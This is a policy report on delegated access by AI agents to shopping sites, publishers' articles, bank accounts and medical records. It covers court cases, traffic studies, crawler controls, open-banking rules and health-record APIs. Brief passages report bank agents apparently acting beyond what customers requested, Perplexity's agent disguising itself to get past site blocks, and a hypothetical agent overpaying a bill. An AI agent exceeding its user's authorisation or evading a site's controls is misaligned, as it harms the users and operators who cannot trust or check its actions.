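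EFF warns that a law against using unapproved software on a website would affect much more than shopping agents. It could also cover password managers, which fill in forms, and screen readers, which present pages to blind people in a way the site's designer did not choose. In 2020 Facebook used anti-hacking laws to threaten the developers of the Friendly Social Browser, which changed how Facebook looked. Small developers may give up when they receive such threats because, unlike large companies, they can't afford to fight them.

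EFF also cites research that companies would rather prevent. ProPublica journalists used software that imitated an Amazon customer and found that the site's ranking hid the best deals from many shoppers. Researchers studying Airbnb used automated browsers to send inquiries to hosts and found that hosts were 16% less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*.

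The other main argument is about competition. Agents can compare prices across many shops, and airlines and other companies have used the CFAA against comparison tools for over twenty years. Amazon has a direct interest in the outcome because it offers its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and a "Buy for Me" feature that completes purchases on other retailers' websites. If Amazon blocks rival agents from its store while sending its own to other retailers' sites, it has an advantage that has little to do with the quality of its agent. Its security concerns may still be sincere.

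These arguments are strongest for public pages and for tools that work entirely on the user's device, and weaker for agents that send the contents of a private account to another company. Goldman doubts there is an easy answer, because ordinary people cannot be expected to check whether they have permission each time they visit a website, yet operators need some way to keep out hostile visitors. He expects operators to claim more power than they need.

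### A presumption that the agent is authorised

Wu proposes that courts presume an agent carrying out a user's task shares the user's authorisation to enter the site, wherever the software runs. To rebut the presumption, the site would have to show that the provider had used a particular visit for its own purposes. The idea comes from the law of agency, under which someone who acts for another person has authority only for the assigned task and whatever is reasonably needed to complete it.

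Under this rule, an agent could open the clinic's portal, look at free slots and move the patient's appointment, whether it ran on her laptop or in a data centre. If the agent also copied every doctor's timetable so that its maker could sell a booking directory, the presumption would no longer protect it. In Wu's view, Perplexity's disguise would not count against the company, because the evidence so far shows only that it was still doing what its customers had asked.

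Wu anticipates the objection that a site's operator never sees the user's instructions and so cannot tell when an agent has strayed from them. He replies that the operator can examine the requests that reach its servers and obtain the rest of the evidence through a lawsuit. Amazon may be able to do this, but few clinics could afford to. The rule would also be hard to apply when an agent serves both its user and its maker in the same visit, for example by buying the lamp the user asked for but choosing the seller that pays the maker a commission.

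The presumption would make the law more predictable for developers, and it fits the purpose of an anti-hacking statute better than a rule that depends on which computer sends the request. It would not give the patient a right to have her agent admitted, because Wu would still let sites block agents, close accounts and enforce their terms. He expects most access to come through negotiated arrangements, such as Shopify's tools for selling through agents.

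## Access to publishers' content

A shop that lets an AI agent use its site can still make a sale, but a magazine may earn nothing when an assistant reads an article and relays the contents to a user, because magazines earn most of their money when people visit their pages.

### The old exchange

For about thirty years, most sites let search engines copy their pages for free, and search engines sent them visitors in return. A health magazine could show those visitors advertisements, invite them to subscribe and learn which subjects interested them.

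Suppose the patient wants to know whether eczema gets worse in winter. A search engine used to give her a list of links with a line or two from each page. Google may now put an AI Overview, a summary written by a language model, above the links. If she asks ChatGPT instead, she may never see a list of links. The magazine's article can contribute to her answer in three ways.

| Use | What the AI company does with the article | What the magazine may get |
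|---|---|---|
| Training | Adds it to the text from which a model learns | Usually no link and no visit |
| Search | Keeps a copy in an index and draws on it for many people's answers | A link beside the answer, and sometimes a click |
| Fetching at a user's request | Opens the page once to answer one person's question | A link, and a request that its server can count |

Grounding means basing an answer on pages the system has looked up, as in the last two rows. A publisher can stop an article from being used for grounding at any time, and later answers will no longer draw on it. Training is harder to undo, and Google has told the UK's competition regulator that it could not feasibly remove content already added to its search models.

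### How many clicks AI answers take

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) is the usual baseline. Pew tracked the browsing of 900 consenting American adults in March 2025 and collected 68,879 different Google searches, about 18% of which produced an AI Overview. People clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits to pages without an Overview and on 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked a link inside the Overview on 1% of visits to pages that had one.

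Google said the study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*. It did have weaknesses. Pew reran people's searches in April instead of recording the results pages they saw, and Google may have shown different summaries the second time. Google also shows Overviews more often for long searches and questions, which may attract fewer clicks anyway. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Pew's researchers (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) later adjusted for the length and wording of each search and for each person's habits. Searches with Overviews still led to fewer clicks, but the researchers could not say that the Overviews were the cause.

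Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested this with an experiment. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 Americans who installed a Chrome extension on their computers. The extension hid AI Overviews from 374 of them, chosen at random, and moved the other results up. Another 396 saw Google as usual, and the rest got AI Mode. Over 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change or were unsure.

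When a search triggered an Overview, people who saw it clicked through to other websites 38% less often than people who had it hidden (an average of 0.38 clicks per search, compared with 0.61). The Overview also raised the share of searches without any such click from 54% to 72%. The two groups behaved alike on searches that triggered no Overview, which suggests that nothing else about the extension affected them.

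Almost all of the effect came from Overviews at the very top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. Hiding Overviews did not make people less satisfied with their searches. Google has argued that visitors who click through from pages with Overviews are more valuable to websites. In an article on a revised version of the study, Agarwal and Sen report no difference in how long such visitors stayed or how quickly they left.

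The effect on all searches is smaller because only 42% triggered an Overview. At the rates in the experiment, 100 searches would produce about 62 clicks without Overviews and 52 or 53 with them, a fall of about 16%. That fall will grow if Google shows Overviews more often. The figure comes from paid volunteers using desktop computers for two weeks, so it may not apply to phones. It also does not measure how much any particular site lost.

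Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, measured the loss of search traffic to Wikipedia. Google introduced AI Overviews to all American users in May 2024 but did not bring them to the EU by default until 2025. The researchers therefore compared search visits to about half a million English articles with visits to the same articles in German, and did the same for French. English visits fell by 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French, or roughly 100 million visits a month.

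About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If American readers accounted for the whole loss, their search visits would have fallen by 12% to 14%. That decline is close to the experiment's result, but the periods differ, and something else that affected English-language readers in 2024 could have contributed.

Publishers' own figures are more dramatic but harder to interpret. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey in which premium publishers' visits from Google fell by a median of 10% year on year over eight weeks in mid-2025. It also cites a travel blog, The Planet D, that closed after losing 90% of its traffic. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, but Overviews did not exist for the first two of those years.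 *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) finds that the number of people going directly to news sites also fell after May 2024, which Overviews cannot easily explain because they appear on search pages.

Most of this evidence concerns Google Search. When someone asks ChatGPT or Claude a question, nobody can observe which sites they would have visited otherwise.

### Telling crawlers what they may do

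The software engineer Martijn Koster proposed robots.txt in 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) made it a formal standard in 2022. A magazine that wants to appear in ChatGPT's search results without helping to train OpenAI's models can write:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /
```

A crawler's operator can ignore the rules in a site's robots.txt file, but they have some legal weight in the EU. A 2019 copyright directive lets rights holders opt their work out of commercial data mining by machine-readable means, and AI companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models commit to following robots.txt.

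A more basic limitation is that robots.txt sets rules by crawler rather than by purpose. The magazine has to know the name of every crawler, and if a company uses one crawler to collect pages for two purposes, the magazine cannot allow one and refuse the other. In 2025 the IETF set up a working group to let sites state their preferences by purpose. Under one draft, a site could use the line `Content-Usage: train-ai=n` to ask all crawlers not to use its pages for training. The group found it hard to agree on where ordinary search ends and AI answers begin, the boundary publishers care about most, and compliance with any agreed signal would still be voluntary.

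### Charging for access

Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a standard that several publishers and technology companies backed in September 2025, lets publishers set terms for AI companies that use their pages. A line in robots.txt points to a file in which the publisher can ask for credit, a subscription, a fee per crawl or a fee each time an answer uses the page. A collective can also negotiate for many publishers together, as royalty societies do for musicians. An AI company that ignores the terms has not agreed to pay, so the publisher has to sue it or block it.

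The traffic of about a fifth of all websites passes through Cloudflare's network, so the company can block AI crawlers from reaching those sites. In July 2025 it began blocking them on new customers' sites unless the owner chose to let them in. It also began testing pay-per-crawl, a system that lets site owners charge AI companies for crawling their sites.

1. A crawler requests a page.
2. Cloudflare replies with the web's rarely used code 402, "Payment Required", and the site's price.
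3. If the crawler's operator accepts the price, the crawler repeats the request with a line saying so.
4. Cloudflare sends the page, charges the operator and passes the money to the site.

This works only if Cloudflare recognises the crawler. A program that imitates an ordinary browser may get the page without paying. The August ruling on Perplexity's browser suggests that hacking law will not always help the site.

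A fee per crawl can bear little relation to what a publisher loses. Suppose a magazine earns $20 from advertising for every 1,000 visits and charges crawlers one cent per request. Its most popular article gets 10,000 visits a month from search, and an obscure one gets 10. If AI answers take 38% of the visits to each, the magazine loses $76 a month on the popular article and about 8 cents on the obscure one, but the fee per request is the same for both.

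| Article and how the AI company reads it | Visits lost each month | Advertising income lost | Requests | Fees received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular, crawled once a day and answered from the stored copy | 3,800 | $76 | 30 | $0.30 |
| Popular, fetched again for each person who would have visited | 3,800 | $76 | 3,800 | $38 |
| Obscure, crawled once a day | About 4 | $0.08 | 30 | $0.30 |

To recover $76 from daily crawls of the popular article, the magazine would have to charge $2.53 per crawl. Two cents per fetch would be enough if the assistant fetched the page separately for each reader. At one cent per crawl, the magazine would earn more from crawls of the obscure article than it loses on it, so an AI company would probably crawl it less often. Charging for each use in an answer would match the loss more closely, but only the AI company can count those uses.

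The calculation also leaves out the value of readers who would have subscribed or come back. Agarwal and Sen argue that even a payment for every citation would leave publishers uncompensated for much of that value.

### Why publishers find it hard to refuse Google

Publishers can block OpenAI's or Anthropic's crawlers without disappearing from Google. Refusing Google's AI features has been harder, because Googlebot collects pages for both ordinary results and AI Overviews. A robots.txt setting called Google-Extended keeps a site's pages out of Gemini's training and answers but has no effect on Overviews. Publishers could hide their text from Overviews with a tag called "nosnippet", but this also removed the descriptions under their ordinary search results.

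The News Media Association, which represents British news publishers, calls this "compelled consent to crawling". As with AMP, publishers could refuse only if they could do without the readers.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, intervened on 3 June 2026. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) obliges Google to:

- let publishers withhold their pages from both training and grounding, in Search and in other products such as Gemini;
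- leave their ranking and display in ordinary results unchanged if they do;
- give them figures on how people engage with their content in Search's AI features;
- take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately, and give users a clear way to reach them.

It covers publishers worldwide, but only for answers Google shows to people in the UK. Most of it took effect six months later, in early December, and Google has until March 2027 to let publishers choose page by page. A magazine could then, for example, withhold its investigations and leave its recipes available.

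Publishers wanted more control, with a separate choice for each AI feature and each use, but the CMA thought this would make the controls too complicated. Google had argued that publishers who allowed grounding to get traffic, but opted out of training, would be free-riding on models made possible by others' content. The CMA still allowed Google to use withheld pages that it finds in open-source datasets, because anyone can use those datasets.

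Many publishers also wanted Google to run a separate crawler for AI. The CMA judged this about as effective as the new controls but less proportionate. Pages from the search crawler could still reach AI products inside Google, so the regulator would have to check Google's systems either way. But publishers could at least have blocked a separate crawler themselves, without relying on Google to honour a setting.

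A publisher that opts out may gain little if its competitors stay in. Google can still answer the eczema question from nine other health sites, so the magazine loses its link in the Overview and the patient still has no need to click. Google would have a strong reason to offer better terms only if many good sources withdrew together. *Public Comment CMA Google SMS Proposed Conduct Requirements* (2026), from KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, argues more broadly that the CMA's proposals did not address the causes of Google's market power. The CMA has said it will bring forward work on a "fair exchange of value" if needed.

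The EU has yet to impose a comparable remedy. In December 2025 the European Commission announced a formal antitrust case in *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google*. Loyens & Loeff's *Formal investigation and alleged anti-competitive practices* explains the concern that publishers were not appropriately paid for the use of their content in AI Overviews and AI Mode, and could not refuse that use without losing access to Google Search. The Commission is also examining whether Google's privileged access to content puts rival AI developers at a disadvantage. A remedy for those rivals could conflict with one for publishers, since rivals want more access to content and publishers want more control over it.

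### Google's payments

*Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) describes an "AI contribution pilot" that pays some publishers when Google judges that their content has "significantly" contributed to a response in Gemini, AI Overviews or AI Mode. Participants see a monthly amount in Search Console, Google's dashboard for site owners, but not how Google calculated it. Google confirmed that it was running an early-stage test.

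Google pays about 100 publishers for AI Overviews, according to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*. One earned more than $1 million over a year and another received roughly $50,000 to $60,000. If a publisher earns $20 in advertising per 1,000 visits, $55,000 would replace the income from 2.75 million visits. Outsiders cannot judge whether that is generous because they cannot tell how many visits the publisher lost.

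The word "significantly" is also a problem. The CMA dropped a similar term, "significant contribution", from its guidance on crediting sources because it was ambiguous and because it is technically hard to identify which sources meet it. Google is paying publishers according to a similarly uncertain measure, and they cannot check the result. Their main protection is that they can leave the pilot at any time.

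Digiday's *Google has drawn its AI payment lines* reports that Google told UK lawmakers it would pay for access to content but not for training on it, so the pilot does not mean that the company accepts a general duty to pay.

### Payment and the open web

Publishers argue that someone has to pay for the reporting and research that AI answers depend on. If visits fall and no other income makes up for the loss, some publishers will close and others will put their articles behind a login. Assistants would then have less to draw on, so the companies that make them have some interest in preventing this. But each company would prefer its rivals to pay, since a page is just as useful to it whether or not it has paid.

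Google's best historical argument comes from earlier disputes over news aggregators. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research showing that Spanish publishers lost traffic when Google News was unavailable in Spain, even though publishers had complained that it took their readers. But aggregators mainly sent people to the articles, whereas an AI Overview often removes the reason to visit them. The effect varies by site, and they also cite evidence that discussion increased on Reddit, which Overviews often use as a source.

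Advocates of an open web worry that charging for content would make it harder for newcomers to compete. Suppose 1,000 publishers each charge $100,000 a year for a licence. An assistant with a billion users would pay 10 cents per user, while a newcomer with a million users would pay $100 per user. Charging per crawl creates a similar barrier. At one cent a page, an index of ten billion pages would cost a newcomer $100 million before it had any users.

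Licences can also be exclusive, either by contract or in effect. In 2024 Reddit agreed to license its posts to Google, reportedly for $60 million a year. It later blocked crawlers whose operators had not accepted its terms, which left Google as the only major search engine showing recent Reddit posts. Reddit said the block was unrelated to the deal, and it also licensed its posts to OpenAI. If a newspaper sold its archive to only one assistant, readers who used that assistant would have a new reason not to switch to a different one. Agarwal and Sen point out that large publishers are the most likely to get such deals, because small ones have little bargaining power.

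Charging a fee each time an assistant uses an article in an answer would put less of a burden on small assistants. If an assistant paid one cent per use and used 200 articles a year for each user, it would pay $2 per user annually whether it had a million users or a billion. Small publishers could join through a collective and receive the same rate as large ones. This system would require publishers to offer every assistant the same published terms, which large publishers may resist because a single rich buyer might pay more.

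Archives and academic researchers have no revenue to pay even one cent, so they would need free access. Publishers have reason to be wary of granting it, because an AI company can collect their pages from the archive instead. In August 2025 Reddit restricted the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which preserves old web pages, saying that AI companies had used it to get around Reddit's rules. The CMA's exception for open-source datasets leaves a similar gap. Archives could limit bulk downloads and still let people read individual pages, but this would also hinder researchers who need large collections.

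Arcep recommends balancing fair payment against access for new companies. It suggests trying very small automatic payments and using trusted third parties to manage rights and money. It cites France's rules for digital newsstands, which must carry political and general news publications on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms when their publishers ask. A similar duty on assistants would protect a small newspaper from exclusion but would not set the price.

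A trusted third party would be especially useful for counting how often an assistant uses each article. When publishers are paid per use, as in Google's pilot, the company that owes the money also holds the only record of that use. An independent auditor could check samples of answers against the payments, much as the EU will require auditors to check the companies that receive Google's search data.

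## Bank records and the move from shared passwords to regulated access

A bank statement is a record of the customer's own money, unlike a magazine article that an assistant reads, which belongs to the magazine. Customers have used software to fetch their bank records since about 1999, often against their banks' wishes, so banking has more experience with delegated access than any other industry.

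### Copying the screen

Mint, a free American budgeting app launched in 2007, showed all of a user's accounts in one place. Users gave it their username and password for each bank, and a program then used these to retrieve their account information.

1. It logged in to the bank's website as if it were her.
2. It picked out the balances and transactions from the page's code.
3. It stored them for the app and logged in again later for new ones, often every day.

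This method is called screen scraping. Most apps used an aggregator to do this, a company that maintains connections to thousands of banks and sells the data to many apps. Yodlee was an early aggregator, and Plaid is now the best known in the US.

Banks disliked the extra traffic and didn't want other companies storing their customers' passwords. In late 2015 several large American banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo, temporarily cut off or slowed aggregators' access. Budgeting apps stopped updating, and many customers blamed the bank. From 2017, banks and aggregators increasingly signed contracts that replaced shared passwords with APIs.

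### Passwords and tokens compared

With an API, the app uses a token from the bank instead of the customer's password, much as the patient's assistant used a token from her clinic.

| | Shared password | Permission token |
|---|---|---|
| What the app can do | Almost anything the customer can | Only what she approved, such as reading balances |
| When access ends | When she changes the password | When the token expires or she cancels it |
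| Removing one app | Cuts off every other app too | Leaves the others connected |
| What the bank sees | A login that looks like hers | Which company is asking |
| What a thief gains | Her whole account, and any other account with the same password | The token's limited permissions |
| Who selects the data | The app, from anything on the website | The bank, within the law or its contract |

Tokens are much safer, but they give the bank new power over which data other services can read, as the last row shows. A scraper could read the interest rate on a savings account because the website displayed it. A bank that does not want to help a comparison service could leave the rate out of its API.

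A token also has no effect on data that has already left the bank. ChatGPT, for example, can keep "financial memories" about a user, and OpenAI has separate controls for deleting them and for disconnecting an account.

### Access by law in the UK and EU

Open banking lets customers share their account data with other companies, or make payments through them, over secure connections. In 2016 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority ordered the nine largest banks to build and pay for a common set of APIs, which opened in January 2018. The EU directive PSD2 took effect the same month and covered payment accounts across the union, which then included the UK.

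PSD2 created two kinds of regulated service, one that reads accounts and one that starts payments from them. A company needs approval from a national regulator to offer either, but it does not need a contract with the bank. A bank may refuse an approved company only for objective reasons, such as suspected fraud, and must report the refusal to its regulator.

The EU's technical rules also addressed the risk that banks would build poor APIs. When a bank's API fails, approved companies can use the customer website instead, provided they identify themselves, unless a regulator has exempted the bank because its API works well. A bank that wants to end scraping therefore has to offer an API that works at least as well as scraping does.

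Open banking barely existed in the UK in 2018 but had become ordinary by 2025. Open Banking Limited, which maintains the UK's standards, counted 31 million payments in March 2025 and more than 15 million users in July, though someone who connects accounts at two banks may be counted twice.

### Did customers change banks?

The competition authority had acted partly because it found in 2016 that only about 3% of personal customers switched banks in a year. The UK's official switching service handled about a million current-account switches in 2016 and only slightly more in 2024. Open banking has had no obvious effect on this number, which also rises when banks offer new customers cash.

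Switching figures don't count people who open a second account and keep the first. The UK's financial regulator found that digital challengers such as Monzo and Starling increased their share of personal current accounts from about 1% in 2018 to 8% in 2021. But good apps and fee-free spending abroad could explain that growth without open banking.

The evidence is better for borrowing. The economists Tania Babina, Saleem Bahaj, Greg Buchak and colleagues found that small British firms that shared their data were more likely to start borrowing from new lenders, particularly non-bank lenders. A lender that can see two years of a café's takings relies less on the café's bank for information about the business.

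Since 2013 the switching service has also moved a customer's regular payments automatically, usually within seven working days. British customers can therefore easily take both their records and their payments to another bank, but most still stay, seemingly more from habit than lock-in. Laws on moving data between AI assistants could have a similarly modest effect on switching, though an assistant that compared accounts and filled in the forms might overcome some of the habit.

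Predictions about banking have been wrong before. Open Banker's *Who Does the Agent Work For?* notes that by 1999 pundits expected internet-only banks to dominate American deposits within a decade. None of those banks survived as an independent company, and the established banks adopted the technology.

### The American rule

In the US, contracts governed access first, and the law still lags behind. Section 1033 of a 2010 statute requires banks to give customers their transaction data on request. *Personal Financial Data Rights*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), notes that this duty is subject to rules written by the bureau, which is the federal regulator for consumer financial products.

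The CFPB's rule, completed in October 2024, would have required banks to share a customer's data with companies she authorised, generally without charge. Banking Dive reports that a company would have had to ask the customer again after a year to keep its access, and to delete her data if she withdrew permission. The largest institutions had until April 2026 to comply and the smallest covered ones until 2030. Banks with less than $850 million in assets were exempt.

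Banks objected that the CFPB had exceeded its powers. In Loyd's *CBA Welcomes CFPB’s Decision to Revise Biden-Era Section 1033 Rule*, the Consumer Bankers Association's president said that broad data sharing created risks of fraud and breaches. Under the Trump administration, the CFPB reopened the rule in August 2025. That October, a federal court in Kentucky barred it from enforcing the 2024 version, according to Cooley's *Personal Financial Data Rights Interim Final Rule Expected Soon*.

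The CFPB then planned a quick interim rule because it expected to run out of money. After receiving $145 million, it returned to the slower process that includes public comments, according to Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Returns to Full Open-Banking Rewrite After Cash Infusion* (2026). By early August 2026 it had sent a new proposal to the White House for review, but the text was not yet public, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026). The CFPB must publish the proposal and consider comments before it can adopt a final rule, so American banks probably ended 2026 without an enforceable federal duty to share data with apps. *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (Berry, 2026) reports that experts expect a lawsuit from either the banks or the financial technology companies, depending on how the proposal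 treats fees.

### JPMorgan's fees

In July 2025, while the rule's future was in doubt, JPMorgan told aggregators that it would start charging for customers' data. Press reports put the cost to Plaid at about $300 million a year, roughly three-quarters of its 2024 revenue. JPMorgan and Plaid signed a paid agreement in September 2025, and by November JPMorgan had similar deals with the aggregators behind more than 95% of the data requests it received. The prices are secret, but JPMorgan reportedly accepted less than it first asked for.

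JPMorgan argues that aggregators profit from systems that it pays to build and protect. It counted 1.89 billion requests from them in June 2025. Only 13% came from customers making transactions, according to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026). The other 87% may still have been useful, because an app that warns of a low balance has to check the balance even when the customer isn't using the app. But an aggregator that pays nothing per request has little reason to avoid unnecessary checks.

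At June's reported rate, JPMorgan would receive about 22.7 billion requests a year from all aggregators. Spread across all of them, the reported $300 million would come to roughly 1.3 cents per request. Plaid made only some of those requests, so the average price first proposed must have been higher. Reddit's price, which led Apollo to shut down, was about a fiftieth of 1.3 cents. Bank records need far more protection than public posts, but JPMorgan would have to show that the difference in price reflects its costs.

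At 1.3 cents a request, checking one account four times a day would cost an assistant's provider about $19 a year. A $20 monthly subscription could cover that, but the provider of a free assistant might drop the feature or rely on advertising. The bank would pay no such fee for its own app.

JPMorgan also reportedly proposed higher fees for companies that used the data for payments. Providing an account number costs a bank about the same whatever the app does with it, so the higher fees are hard to justify as cost recovery. "Pay-by-bank" services, which move money directly from the buyer's account, compete with the cards on which banks earn fees from shops. Supporters of free access add that customers already pay for the bank's systems through account fees and low interest on deposits.

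The UK separates basic access from extras. The nine banks must provide account data and single payments free of charge to the companies that use them. They must also let customers authorise repeated transfers between their own accounts, within limits the customers set. For other services, such as repeated payments to shops, banks can negotiate a fee. A similar division would suit assistants, with a free allowance for ordinary checks and a published, cost-based price for heavier use. The allowance would need regular review, because an agent that watches an account all day makes many more requests than a budgeting app.

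### Assistants in bank accounts

AI assistants now use these channels, mostly to read account data. ChatGPT began connecting to American bank accounts through Plaid in May 2026, at first for subscribers to its expensive Pro plan. Quartz (2026) reports that ChatGPT could connect to more than 12,000 institutions, including Chase, but could not move money. Meta's Muse also uses Plaid to read balances, transactions and investments.

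Scalable Capital, a German bank, went further in August 2026 by letting customers place trades through ChatGPT, Claude or Grok (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). The customer has to approve each trade, and the assistant cannot make payments or withdraw money. The bank built this access itself, so it sets the limits and remains the regulated firm that carries out the trades.

Agents that log in with a customer's password have revived the old dispute over scraping. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that major American banks have detected such agents in customers' accounts, that some apparently did things the customer had not requested, and that some have phoned call centres. Mills relies on unnamed sources, and Morgan Stanley, which has begun blocking outside agents, said it had seen no "rogue" ones on its platforms. But several of the sources said banks often cannot tell whether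 an agent is following its user's instructions, a problem one would expect from the table above.

JPMorgan blocks outside agents that use customers' passwords but supports data sharing through open-banking providers. It has sound security reasons for this policy, but the policy also steers assistants towards the channel JPMorgan charges for, so the block and the fee are hard to assess separately.

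### Who certifies the requester

In the UK and EU, an AI assistant provider that wants to read bank accounts must get a regulator's approval or work through a company that has it. A small provider can therefore gain access without persuading each bank, and a bank cannot exclude a provider simply for being a competitor. In the US, no agency issues a licence specifically for reading bank data. ChatGPT's access depends on Plaid's arrangements with the banks, and a new assistant would need a data aggregator such as Plaid that is willing to serve it.

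The CFPB's review could narrow access further. The 2010 statute gives rights to a consumer and to an "agent, trustee, or representative" acting for her, and the CFPB has asked who can serve as a "representative". It raised the possibility of limiting that role to those with a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put the customer's interests first. Many data-sharing apps would fail that test, but the "agent advocates" that Kapoor and colleagues propose could meet it if their makers accepted the duty.

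Requiring regulatory approval can shut out hobbyists. Someone who runs an open model on her laptop could once write a scraper for her own bank account, but she is unlikely to get approval for it. Banks could let customers issue themselves read-only tokens for personal use, which would pose little risk to anyone else.

A licence also applies to a company, so it shows little about what the company's agent will do on a particular day. Meta and Sierra, an AI customer-service company, are developing "Poppy", a protocol through which a personal agent would identify itself and get its user's permission. The protocol could help a bank connect a request to a customer's consent, but it would not replace limits on what the agent can do.

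### Who pays for a mistake

Suppose a customer gives an agent her bank password and asks it to pay a $150 clinic bill, but it sends $1,500. American law may leave her with the loss. A federal law limits customers' losses from unauthorised electronic transfers, often to $50 if they report them quickly. But a transfer is generally not unauthorised under that law if the customer gave her login to the person who made it and had not told the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions.

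If a court treated the agent as the customer's tool, as the Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's Assistant under hacking law, the bank could argue that she made the payment herself. The bank could instead argue that she had handed over her login if the court treated the agent's provider as a separate party. She would have a better claim if an attacker had hijacked the agent, because she never gave the attacker permission. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that JPMorgan executives have warned that customers could be liable for what an agent does with their credentials. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect such cases to test how far consumer protection law extends.

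PSD2 is clearer when the payment goes through an approved payment service. The customer's bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and the customer does not have to work out first which company made the error. If the payment service was at fault, it must compensate the bank, and it must carry insurance or a similar guarantee to cover that liability.

Even this system has a gap when an agent makes the payment. If she approved a payment of exactly 150 euros, a payment of 1,500 was unauthorised. If she told her assistant to pay whatever the clinic asked and it misread the bill, the payment may count as authorised, and she would have to pursue the assistant's maker. A token with a spending limit would reduce the possible loss and provide clearer evidence of what she had approved. The bank could then cover payments above the limit, and the assistant's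 maker could cover its agent's errors below it. Small developers would need insurance to accept that responsibility, and insurers would first need data on how often agents pay the wrong amount.

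## Medical records

American patients have a stronger right to send their medical records to an app than American bank customers have to send their transactions. But medical records are harder to move. A bank transaction is mostly a date and an amount, while a medical record may include doctors' notes, X-rays and years of test results, scattered across several hospitals that use different software.

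### From the hospital to the assistant

Suppose the patient's dermatologist orders a blood test at a hospital. The hospital stores the result in an electronic health record system, which it buys from a vendor. Epic, the largest American vendor, supplies about two-fifths of the country's general hospitals. It also makes MyChart, the portal where many patients see their results.

Hospitals lose some Medicare income if they don't use certified record systems, and a certified system must offer an API that follows FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources). FHIR is an open standard from HL7, a nonprofit. It divides a record into small units, such as a prescription, an appointment or a test result. In simplified form, the patient's result might look like this:

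```json
{"resourceType": "Observation",
 "status": "final",
 "code": {"text": "Total IgE"},
 "effectiveDateTime": "2026-11-03",
 "valueQuantity": {"value": 310, "unit": "kU/L"}}
```

An app that can read this result can read the same test from another hospital with little extra work. But the federal requirement covers only a standard list of data, so a hospital may hold a lot of data that its API does not supply.

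The patient can get the result into ChatGPT by using her portal login, as OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* explains.

1. She opens the Health tab in ChatGPT and searches for her hospital.
2. She signs in to the hospital's portal and agrees to share her records.
3. The hospital's system issues a token, which an intermediary uses to fetch the records. When OpenAI announced the feature in January 2026, it named the health data company b.well as its supplier.
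4. ChatGPT keeps a synced copy, which it can use in any conversation if she allows it.

Someone treated at six hospitals may need six logins to see their records. The alternative is TEFCA (the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement), a set of federal rules and contracts that has linked large health information networks since December 2023. A patient proves her identity once, and an intermediary asks the networks for records that match her name, date of birth and address. HealthEx, which can use TEFCA, supplies records to Claude. Anthropic introduced this connection in January 2026 for paying subscribers in the US.

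Several organisations can refuse or charge along the way.

| Who | When it can refuse | Whom it can charge |
|---|---|---|
| Record vendor, such as Epic | It may check that an app's developer is genuine, but needs a legal reason to turn away a patient's app. | The hospital, but not the patient's app for ordinary access |
| Hospital or clinic | Only for limited reasons, such as a risk of physical harm | Nobody, for an electronic transfer to the patient's app |
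| TEFCA network | When an identity check fails or a member breaks the rules | The organisations that join it |
| Intermediary, such as b.well or HealthEx | It can choose which assistants to supply. | Usually the company that wants the records |
| Assistant's provider | It chooses the countries, subscription plans and hospitals it supports. | Its users |

Small assistant providers are the most dependent on the intermediary, much as new budgeting apps depend on an aggregator. They could connect directly to each hospital's API, but would then have to register with many vendors and maintain thousands of connections.

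Epic runs a TEFCA network as well as the record system and the portal, and in August 2025 it announced its own AI assistants, including one for patients called Emmie. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) is the federal regulator for health records software. Its *Where are we and where do we go from here?* (2026) includes guidance that a vendor would probably break the law by restricting which TEFCA network its customers use. ONC is especially concerned when the excluded network competes with the vendor.

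ChatGPT's link to medical records is read-only. ChatGPT can explain a patient's blood test results and compare them with last year's, but it cannot use the link to correct a mistake in her hospital record or move her appointment.

### The link for clinicians

Her dermatologist can reach the same result through a different connection, which OpenAI launched in September 2026. OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* explains that the hospital's Epic team must first download and enable OpenAI's app. An administrator then enters the address of the hospital's FHIR API and decides which staff may use the plugin. Each clinician signs in with their own Epic account and sees only the charts they could already open.

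This link is also read-only. It cannot place an order or send a patient a message, so a clinician who wants to act on ChatGPT's summary has to go back to Epic.

The two links differ mainly in how freely a hospital can refuse them. It can decline the clinicians' plugin for any reason, including cost or doubts about AI, but it needs a legal justification for refusing a patient's request to send her own records to an app. The privacy rules differ too. Under HIPAA, the main US medical privacy law, the hospital needs an agreement with OpenAI before clinicians use the plugin with real patients. OpenAI offers no such agreement for the consumer version.

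### Information blocking

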